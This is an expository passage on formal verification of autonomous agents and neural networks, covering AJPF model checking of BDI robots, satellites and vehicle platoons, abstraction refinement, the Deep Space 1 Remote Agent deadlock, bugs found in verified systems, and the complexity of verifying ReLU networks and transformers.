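Dennis and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of agent. For each, AJPF gave the agent every possible combination of the sensor reports and messages being considered, including physically impossible ones. A proof therefore holds whatever the sensors report, but each additional yes-or-no report can double the number of cases to explore at every step.

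The first agent was a robot searching a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. An automatic theorem prover used this result to derive that the robot really finds the person, assuming that the sensors and motors work and that the person stays in one place. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

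They then added a second robot that lifts rubble. AJPF checked separately that the searcher sends a message when it finds somebody and that the lifter acts on such a message. A short proof combined the two results under the assumption that messages arrive. This avoids exploring the robots' joint states.

The satellite agents were a harder test because engineers had written and tested them before anyone planned to verify them. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster breaks. The table gives some of the results from verification runs on a laptop. Each state combines a state of the program with a state of the automaton for the requirement.

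| Requirement | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, if one particular thruster may fail but switching fuel lines always repairs it | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| If any of the three thrusters may fail, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
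| The leader eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| Whenever the leader believes the four are in a square, it will eventually believe they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

These requirements also depend on assumptions, for example that the manoeuvre-planning software always delivers a plan, or that the other satellites always answer the leader. For the second row, Dennis and colleagues wanted to let all three thrusters fail, but the automaton for the longer formula became too large to construct in a reasonable time.

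The verification still exposed situations that simulation and hardware tests had missed, such as a thruster breaking after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or breaking again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans to handle them.

In the third study, a separate proof covered part of what the choice rule leaves open. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars do not collide if they obey certain constraints on distance and acceleration. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent whose goals also include driving at the speed limit and overtaking according to the British Highway Code. They used AJPF to verify that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes the lane change is safe. The extra goals therefore don't lead it to break the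 constraints, but this assumes that the car correctly calculates what is safe from its sensor data.

### Platoons and unmanned aircraft

In a vehicle platoon, cars or lorries follow a leader driven by a person, and an agent in each vehicle negotiates when to join or leave. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues wrote these agents in Gwendolen for *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016). One requirement is that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes that the leader has agreed to let it join. Verifying a single agent took AJPF around 12 hours, so verifying the whole platoon was infeasible.

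They therefore split the problem. AJPF checked each agent separately, with all possible messages and sensor reports. For the whole platoon, they built a simpler model by hand that leaves out the agents' reasoning and keeps only their messages and timing. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, analysed a leader and three vehicles in less than three seconds. It showed, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each manoeuvre takes as long as the engineers estimated. Kamali and colleagues proved that the two sets of results can be combined, because no requirement refers to both beliefs and clock times and the agents' calculations take negligible time.

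AJPF checked the same agent code that drove the vehicles in the team's simulator, and the team was also building a real vehicle to run it. But they had to leave out two procedures, one for keeping the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay and one for dissolving it if the delay persisted, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) extended the approach to the space on the road that each vehicle occupies or intends to move into.

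The same division of labour suits unmanned aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a typical design in which an autopilot flies to the chosen destination and the agent is involved only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF to check such an agent against a few of Britain's Rules of the Air, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right.

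### Keeping the decision-maker small

In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, Fisher advises designers to keep the decision-making agent as small as possible. He thinks that rules remain fairly easy to understand as their number grows, but that proof "does not scale so well". Asked to compare a system of 100,000 rules with a network of 100,000 nodes, he hoped that a logical language could reduce the rules to 1,000 or even 100.

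A smaller agent is easier to verify, but a proof about it covers less of the robot's behaviour. In Fisher's designs, modules outside the agent do the planning, and the agent only chooses between the plans they offer. If every plan is dangerous in a way the agent has no belief about, the agent can choose correctly and still cause harm.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, took this approach about as far as it can go. Their robot inspects stores of nuclear waste. Ordinary unverified software steers it, and a Gwendolen agent with a single plan supervises. When the agent comes to believe that an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop command and records the belief that the robot has stopped. AJPF verified one property:

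G(Bel too_close → F Bel stopped)

The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Because AJPF supports neither explicit timing nor the operator X, "immediately" became "eventually". The agent itself adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the command, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. The simulated environment printed in the paper supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never the belief "too close". If the full environment also never supplies "too close", the plan never runs during the check, and the property would hold for any program.

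Benjumea and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to model the component that passes speed commands to the wheels, and proved three short statements about it. One is that after a stop request the component sends only zero-speed commands. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time people moved cones or barrels into its path. They point out that stopping does not guarantee safety, since the robot may have stopped next to a hazard.

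*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a BDI agent for high-level decisions, for example one written in Gwendolen and verified with AJPF. It favours this approach because AJPF checks the actual program before it runs, so verification doesn't slow the agent in operation. It also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can judge whether the formulas match the system's requirements.

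### Proving instead of searching

Theorem proving is the main alternative to exploring states. It is most developed for GOAL, a BDI language in which an agent chooses its next action using "if condition then action" rules. De Boer and colleagues gave GOAL a proof system based on Hoare triples. A triple {φ} a {ψ} means that if φ is true before action a, ψ is true after it. For example, if the delivery robot believes it is in the dock before it moves to the corridor, it believes it is in the corridor afterwards.

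To prove that an agent reaches a goal, the verifier divides its route into stages. For each stage, the verifier shows that every action the agent might take either leaves it at that stage or brings it to the next one, and that at least one action brings it to the next. In *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, Jensen (2021) did this for an agent that has to fetch one red block from another room. Jensen derived Hoare triples, which state what holds before and after each action, from the program's code and proved that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block.

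The proof assumes that only the agent changes anything, that every action has one certain and immediate result, and that the agent knows from the start where the block is. The hospital corridor violates the first assumption, because people walk in and out of it. AJPF does not make that assumption, since it tries every combination of the sensor reports it is given. Translating the code into logic also requires a programmer to note which parts of the code record the effects of which action.

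In principle, theorem proving could cover any number of parcels or rooms with a single proof, whereas AJPF has to fix these numbers. Jensen's proof uses a separate formula for each room and block, so it lacks this generality and is similar to model checking. Jensen calls the possible advantage of richer logics speculative. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of general-purpose proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean, which check proofs that people write with some automation. These tools are not tied to one agent language, so they could make agent verification more flexible.

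## What is lost between the verified model and the system that runs?

A proof about an agent is always a proof about a model of the agent and its surroundings. Even with AJPF, which explores the agent program itself, someone must specify the possible sensor readings. An abstraction is a model that omits or merges detail so that a verifier can handle it. Whether a proof carries over to the running robot depends on whether the abstraction allows everything the robot can do.

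### Merging battery levels

Suppose the delivery robot's battery has levels from 0 to 100. Each move to a neighbouring room uses five units, or whatever is left. Loading, unloading and waiting use nothing, and the robot recharges in the dock. Its program leaves the dock only at level 30 or above. The hospital requires that the battery never run out anywhere else:

Battery rule: G(empty → dock)

A delivery takes two moves out and two back, which use 20 units, so the robot obeys the rule. A model checker that keeps every level must handle 12 × 101 = 1,212 states. The designer can reduce this to 36 by merging the levels into three groups: empty (0), low (1–29) and enough (30–100). The merged model has a step from one group to another whenever some level in the first leads to some level in the second. A move from enough can therefore lead to enough or low, and a move from low can lead to low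 or empty.

Every run of the robot has a counterpart in the merged model, with each level replaced by its group. So if no run of the merged model breaks the battery rule, no run of the robot does either, which makes the abstraction sound. The same reasoning works for any LTL requirement whose basic facts the groups preserve, because an LTL requirement must hold on every run. It fails for requirements about what the robot could do. For example, a robot in the ward with three units left cannot get back to the dock, but in the merged model it can, because its battery can stay in the low group for two steps.

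The merged model also has runs that the robot cannot follow, and these cause false alarms. In one, the robot has enough charge in the dock, is low in the corridor and is empty in the ward. Each step is possible from some charge level, but the robot cannot take both in the same run, because leaving the dock with at least 30 units leaves it at least 25 in the corridor, and only levels 1 to 5 there lead to empty.

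Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses false alarms to improve the model. The tool replays each counterexample on the actual levels and reports an error if the robot can follow it. Otherwise, it splits the group where the replay failed and searches again.

| Round | Groups of levels | Run that breaks the rule | Why the robot cannot follow it |
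|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1–29, 30–100 | dock 30–100, corridor 1–29, ward 0 | It has at least 25 units in the corridor, and only 1–5 lead to 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1–5, 6–29, 30–100 | dock 30–100, corridor 6–29, ward 1–5, corridor 0 | It has at least 25 units in the corridor, and only 6–10 lead to 1–5 |
| 3 | 0, 1–5, 6–10, 11–29, 30–100 | None | |

In the third model, the battery can reach 0 only on the fourth move, which ends in the dock, so the model checker has proved the battery rule with 60 states.

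With 101 levels the procedure must stop, because at worst every level gets its own group. For programs with unlimited data, it may keep splitting groups without ever reaching a proof (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). Requirements with "eventually" are especially prone to false alarms. In the merged model, a moment of charging can move the battery from "low" to "enough" or leave it at "low", so the model contains a run in which the robot charges forever and never delivers anything. The designer can exclude this run by assuming that charging eventually ends.

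### A missing behaviour

The battery model has a more serious fault, which no refinement will reveal. It assumes that waiting uses no charge, but the computer and sensors of a real robot might use one unit a minute. A robot that leaves the dock at level 30 reaches the ward with 20 units. If visitors then occupy the corridor for 20 minutes, the corridor rule keeps the robot in the ward until its battery is empty. The proof contains no mistake, and merging the levels was sound relative to the 101-level model, but that model already lacked this behaviour. An extra behaviour in a model causes at worst a false alarm, which somebody will investigate, whereas a missing one can go unnoticed because the proof succeeds.

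*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes two such omissions in a much more detailed model. SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine that translates parts of a program into machine code while running it. AI agents guided by a single researcher wrote its 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks. According to the theorem, the finished executable never crashes, whatever its input. The theorem covers the machine code instruction by instruction, so it does not depend on the C compiler.

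The first version of the model left out the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of instructions that it may need soon. A real processor may run outdated copies after the engine writes new code, unless the engine requests that the operating system clear the cache. SafeJIT made this request but did not check the result, so it would have continued even if the request had failed. The model also assumed that memory addresses stay below a limit that some machines exceed. On such a machine, the engine could have cut off part of an address and accessed the wrong memory.

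Testing had missed both faults, and the proof had succeeded despite them because, as Ebner explains, the formal model contained the same optimistic assumptions as the program. Ebner found the faults in minutes by asking an AI agent based on a different language model which assumptions were unrealistic. With a corrected formal model, the proofs of the existing code failed, and the failures showed which code had to change.

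Some verifiers leave out behaviours deliberately. Bounded model checking of a single function, for example, limits how often each loop repeats and how much of the surrounding program the model includes. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) reports that this method exposed 66 of 89 known memory-safety defects when the researchers followed a systematic procedure. Another eight appeared only after they allowed more loop repetitions, longer strings or more of the program. The remaining 15 stayed hidden, mostly because the model checker ran out of memory. Despite these limits, the method also found 19 previously unknown defects.

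### The Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent stopped working while it was controlling the probe Deep Space 1, in the first operational use of AI in spaceflight. The cause was the same kind of error that a model checker had found two years earlier in a different part of the agent's code. One component of the agent made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they analysed the Executive two years before the failure and again after it.

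In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues modelled how tasks in NASA's Remote Agent, a spacecraft controller, reserve the conditions they depend on. A task that needs the camera on locks that condition in a table, so that no other task turns the camera off. If the condition fails anyway, the daemon, a background process, should detect the failure and interrupt the task. The team condensed about 3,000 lines of LISP into 500 lines of the input language of SPIN, a model checker, and included only a few tasks and conditions. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then needed at most 20 seconds to search a model.

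Havelund and colleagues checked a model of a LISP program to see whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether the tasks that rely on a locked condition eventually stop whenever it fails. The analysis exposed five errors, all of which were also in the LISP code. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made the program repeat some work. But they had simplified the program informally, without proving that the model preserved its errors, so they could not conclude that the code had no others.

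One of the errors lay in how the daemon goes to sleep:

1. The daemon compares the table with the state of the spacecraft and finds no problem.
2. It checks a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so its next action will be to wait for a signal.
3. Before it starts waiting, a condition fails. The signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet listening.
4. The daemon goes to sleep and misses the failure.

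Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the start of the wait a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70 percent of its objectives, but the Executive was stuck. As in the daemon, a signal had arrived between a check and a wait, and this left two tasks each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. More than 300 hours of system tests had never produced the deadlock, which needs very unlikely timing. The engineers found the cause that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives on Friday. They wrote a patch, but the mission team decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur.

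Havelund's group then tested whether their tools could have caught the error. On Friday the engineers gave them the source code without revealing where the fault was. One team read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team, which did not know what the first suspected, modelled those lines in Java. By Sunday morning, Java PathFinder, which then translated Java programs for SPIN, had found the deadlock. The experiment was not completely blind, because the group had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error in the whole program unaided.

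The weekend model was also unsound in one detail. The program counts events without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the team counted modulo 3. After three new events, the model's counter returns to its old value, so the model behaves as if nothing had happened. The deadlock SPIN found was real, but a clean result would not have proved the program free of deadlocks. The group later used an abstraction tool that replaces the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". If the two counts were equal before a new event, they are unequal afterwards. Where the tool cannot determine whether a fact holds after an event, the model allows both possibilities. The tool derives these rules with an automatic logic checker, which makes the abstraction sound.

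Even a sound abstraction in 1997 would not have prevented the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues explain that the first analysis evaluated the method rather than the whole Executive, and that programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended.

### Where verified systems fail

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. They found none in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right.

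Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the shim's surroundings. Verdi's shim assumed that each request arrives in one piece, so a request that arrived in two pieces crashed the server. The shim also deleted its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. A delivery robot also has a shim layer, in the software that turns camera images into the belief *clear*.

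The other five bugs weakened the proofs themselves. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that filters out duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this gap and that their definition of correctness did not cover duplicates. Worse, if the theorem prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood.

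Fonseca and colleagues also went through a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs. Those systems have far more features and users, so the totals are not comparable. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. An error in proved code survives only if a matching error in the specification or the verifier hides it.

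*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs, one of which caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. An AI agent that had not been told the program was verified ran it 105 million times on hostile input.

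| Study | Specifications and proofs | Unverified code | Verification tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Kobeissi | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| kirancodes.me | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Crash tests like the one on lean-zip can't reveal an error in a specification, so the zero in the last row means little. Kobeissi's four cases are more worrying, because they include a wrong constant in a specification and a proof of a false statement. Bhargavan (2026), one of libcrux's makers, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* in February that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), answered with three bugs, two in a specification and one in a proof. The two sides seem to mean different things by "verified code", since a specification can be wrong while the program is right. Bhargavan acknowledges that an older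 library, HACL*, also had two specification errors in nine years, though most of its bugs were in unverified code.

Verification reduces the number of things people have to trust, but some always remain. CopilotVerifier, for example, checks C programs that monitor other systems as they run. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026), its results still depend on the Clang compiler and on the verifier's own description of what Clang's output means. Proof checkers have bugs too. In July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows Lean accepting a sham proof only a few lines long.

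### Beliefs that no program has

Unlike ordinary software, an agent can have a gap between the beliefs a logic attributes to it and those its program stores. BDI logics build on Hintikka's 1962 proposal, which *Possible Worlds Semantics* illustrates with a poker player who considers many deals possible. Like the logic of knowledge, they make agents logically omniscient, meaning that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The agent's program may not store all of these beliefs, so predictions about its actions can be wrong.

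Suppose the robot has stored the beliefs that the lift is broken and that, if the lift is broken, a bed is standing in the corridor. One of its plans is to stay in the dock whenever it believes that a bed is in the corridor. In a BDI logic, that belief follows from the two stored ones, so the designer can prove that the robot will stay. But an interpreter that only compares each plan's condition with the stored beliefs finds no match and does not select the plan, so the robot drives off even though the proof is valid.

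Goals have the same problem. *Pro-attitudes*, from a survey by Wooldridge and Jennings, gives the example of a person who wants to go to the dentist. If going to the dentist necessarily means suffering pain, the logic implies that the person also has the goal of suffering pain. Likewise, a robot with the goal of making a delivery would also have the goal of running down its battery. If the hospital cancelled the delivery, a robot that really had this second goal would look for another way to run down its battery.

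Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, argued that a theory of agents can describe real systems only if it is computationally grounded, meaning that we can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge is grounded because it depends only on the robot's sensors and memory. General BDI logics are not, because they give no way to work out from a robot's code which moments it would like to reach. But a grounded logic can still make agents omniscient, as Halpern and Moses's does.

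Alechina and Logan's 2002 answer was to ascribe beliefs to an agent based on its program's state, and to model a delay before the agent believes the consequences. In one of their logics, the agent acquires all the consequences at the next tick of the clock, and in another it acquires at most one new belief per tick. Both logics are decidable. They also showed that assuming omniscience is harmless for some predictions, but not for predictions about what an agent believes at a particular time. If the robot needs one tick to conclude that a bed is in the corridor and can leave before then, a designer using their logic cannot prove that it stays.

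The verifiers for AgentSpeak and Gwendolen are stricter still, because they count only facts in the belief store as beliefs. The designer loses the convenience of reasoning from one belief to another, but the program holds every belief that appears in a proof. But grounding connects beliefs to the program's memory, not to the corridor, so it does not help a robot whose camera has frozen.

### Can anyone prove that a machine is correct?

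The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that every proof of correctness applies only to a model of the world. One of his examples was an American early-warning system in Greenland, which reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 when its radar picked up the rising moon. A program can satisfy its specification and still fail like this because its designers did not think of the moon. A proof can compare a program with its specification, since both are formal objects, but it cannot compare the specification with the world.

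Another philosopher, James Fetzer, made a related argument about physical computers in 1988. People can prove what a program does on an abstract machine because they define how that machine behaves. A physical computer has parts that may overheat or wear out, so only observation can show that it behaves like the abstract one. Fetzer concluded that program verification cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do.

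The article drew angry letters from computer scientists, who replied that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. All applied mathematics concerns models, and engineers still calculate the load on a bridge even though the steel may have flaws. A proof can greatly reduce how much people need to observe, though Smith and Fetzer are right that it cannot replace observation. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the specifications, the tools and the shim layer, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs without testing any of the proved code. Ebner's theorem reduces the assumptions further by replacing trust in a compiler with trust in a description of the processor's instructions and of the operating system.

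De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had raised a different objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it and use the result, and that nobody will do this for proofs about programs because they are so long and dull. They also thought that constant modification of real software "sounds the death knell for verification", because every change would require a new proof.

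Proof checkers largely answer the first point, because they examine every step, however dull. The second was a strong objection for decades. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, and verifying it again after one new feature took its team about a person-year. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) still noted considerable disagreement about whether building such systems is practical. Donaldson expects the objection to become much weaker now that language models are good at repairing proofs. SafeJIT took four weeks, which supports this view, although its engine is small and its theorem covers only crashes, not the correctness of results.

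However easy proofs become to produce, people still have to read the specification and the model, because no checker can determine whether these describe what they are supposed to. Both are usually much shorter than the proof, and judging them takes different knowledge. A nurse who has seen visitors block the corridor for half an hour may be more likely than a logician to find the fault in the battery model.

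## What can be verified when the agent is a neural network or a language model?

Tools like AJPF verify agent programs that people write, and each plan in these programs has a meaning that a verifier can use. But a neural network's parameters are numbers set by training, and no single parameter corresponds to a rule or a plan. Verifiers can prove narrow properties of small and medium-sized networks but very little about a large language model, so developers mostly check the actions a language model proposes.

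### Why a bound on a network's output is hard to check

A neural network computes in layers. Each node multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a network turns the delivery robot's sensor readings into a speed, and the hospital wants the speed to stay below one metre per second. The verifier has to determine whether any possible reading produces a speed that breaks this bound.

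If no node had a ReLU, the whole network would be one linear function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that the question would then reduce to linear programming, which can be solved in polynomial time. With ReLU nodes, finding a reading that breaks the bound is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published a proof in *Reluplex* (2017), and Sälzer and Lange repaired its flaws in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

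The proof turns a propositional formula into a network. Each basic fact becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause such as a ∨ b ∨ ¬c becomes:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

This is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all are false. If the output is the sum of n such clauses, it reaches n whenever some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. But fractions can also satisfy a clause. For example, a + b + c = 1 when all three are one third. The network therefore adds a correction for each input x:

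ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

The correction is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and negative in between. The output can now reach n only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so the bound "the output stays below n" holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The corresponding part of the original proof accepted every number between 0 and 1, so it did not restrict the inputs to 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

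The certificate for a "yes" answer is a list of which ReLU nodes receive a positive input. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable reading. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is in P if the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit. But to prove the bound, a verifier has to rule out every pattern of positive and non-positive inputs to the nodes, and 300 nodes have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

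Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified networks of that size. Earlier tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The 45 networks they verified came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and advise whether to turn when another aircraft is near. Their algorithm starts with the linear part of the problem and lets ReLU conditions fail temporarily. It then repairs them one by one and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. It proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

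### What the current tools can check

Most leading tools now calculate a range for each node and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide. Suppose x is the robot's distance from the centre line of the corridor, between −1 metre on the left and 1 metre on the right, and a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. To prove a limit of 1.5, the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. On each side one term is 0, so the output is at most 1. The ranges are a sound abstraction, like the merged battery levels. Only nodes whose input can be either positive or negative need splitting.

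Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, show how much this method can verify. The table gives the results for α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's variants get the right label | 1,080 | 100% |
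| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the position of the other aircraft | 186 | 100% |
| Image-classifying transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image do not change the label | 200 | 64.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image do not change the label | 200 | 87.5% |
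| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 do not change the label | 18 | 100% |

"Settled" means that the tool found either a proof or a counterexample. Difficulty depends on more than the network's size. If only one pixel changes, most nodes in even a huge network stay on the same side of zero, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. The transformers are harder partly because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function, and partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy questions.

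The tools also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues counted 17 incorrect or unsupported answers from the second-placed tool and 20 from the fourth, but none from the winner. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of covering all of them, had 437. These counts depend on a rule about rounding, because some counterexamples violate a property on one computer but not on another. With no tolerance for rounding, the second-placed tool had only five. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

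Most of the image properties concern small changes to particular pictures. If the robot's camera network labels a photograph of the corridor "clear", a verifier may be able to prove that slight noise would not change the label. The verifier cannot prove that the network recognises people, because nobody has a formula defining which pixel patterns show a person, so the evidence for that claim has to come from tests on photographs.

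The sentence classifier has a similar gap. One of its two versions detects people asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for many rewordings. α,β-CROWN verified 433 of the boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside a verified box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

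### When the network's output changes its next input

The ACAS Xu properties each cover one piece of advice. They do not establish that two aircraft following the advice stay apart, because each turn changes what the network receives next. Sasaki (2026) makes this distinction between VNN-COMP, which checks networks on their own, and ARCH-COMP, whose category for neural controllers checks their behaviour in a loop with a physical system.

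Errors in the ranges can grow with each pass through the loop. Suppose a controller moves the robot halfway back to the centre line at each step, so that its offset x becomes x − x/2. A robot that starts up to 1 metre away is within a millimetre of the line after ten steps. A verifier that treats the position and the correction as independent adds ±1 metre and ±0.5 metres to get ±1.5 metres after one step, and about ±58 metres after ten. This range is sound but useless. Better tools track how the position and the correction are related, but need more computation.

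The designer can also avoid following the loop by finding a set of safe states that includes the start and that no step leaves, as in the inductive proof of the corridor rule. For continuous motion, a second network can be trained to describe the set, and a verifier then checks it for all states within given limits. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP used this method for control tasks described by two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds, with complete systems of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, half of them with counterexamples, while another tool wrongly accepted one.

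These proofs need a model of how the machine moves, and that model may also be a network. In a benchmark on the stability of a small rotor aircraft, one network approximates the aircraft's motion, so the proof applies to that approximation. A benchmark on taxiing aircraft similarly replaces the camera with a network trained on camera images, which generates a picture from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then covers four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and most tools settled all 60 questions. Their answers cover every picture the generator can produce, but the real camera may produce pictures that the generator can't.

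### Transformers

Language models are mostly transformers, networks that process a sequence of words. In an attention step, each position scores the other positions and combines information from those with high scores. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders that read a text and answer yes or no, as a spam filter does, and whether an algorithm can determine, for every such encoder, if there is a text that makes it answer "yes". Many verification tasks have this form. For example, to check that a filter never accepts a medicine order without a patient's name, a verifier searches for an accepted order that lacks one.

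Whether an encoder outputs "yes" for at least one text is undecidable, and the proof again uses tiles. A text lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The encoder calculates each tile's row and column from its position in the text. It then uses attention to compare each tile with the next tile in its row and the tile in the same column of the next row. It outputs "yes" only if all the colours match and the first and last tiles are the required ones. An algorithm that could decide whether such a text exists would therefore solve a tiling problem that no algorithm can solve. The result still holds if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

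Fixed-precision arithmetic, which real computers use, makes the problem decidable. If each number has b bits, it can take only 2ᵇ values, so the encoder cannot distinguish many of the positions in a very long text. If the markers for position also repeat at regular intervals, parts of the text can be cut without changing whether the encoder accepts it. The verifier then needs to consider only texts up to an exponential length, so the problem is in NEXP. Sälzer and colleagues also proved that it is NEXP-hard if the position markers can be arbitrary.

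The fixed-precision transformers in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) are harder still to verify. Each attention step picks a single position and may look only at earlier or only at later ones. Such a transformer can count up to a double exponential in its own size, so the shortest text it accepts may be that long. The paper proves that checking whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. It also shows how to translate these transformers into LTL formulas, which may be exponentially longer than the transformer.

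Satisfiability becomes NP-complete when the length of the text is limited, if time is measured against the length of the longest allowed text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 words, too many to check one by one. State space models, used in some newer language models, replace attention with a running summary of the text. For these models, satisfiability is undecidable in general, according to *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025), which also studies fixed-width arithmetic as a restricted case.

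The undecidability proof for encoders uses an idealised form of attention that considers only the highest scores. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the smoother form in common use. None of these theorems rules out a proof about one particular language model. In practice, the image transformers in VNN-COMP had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions.

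### Translating instructions into logic

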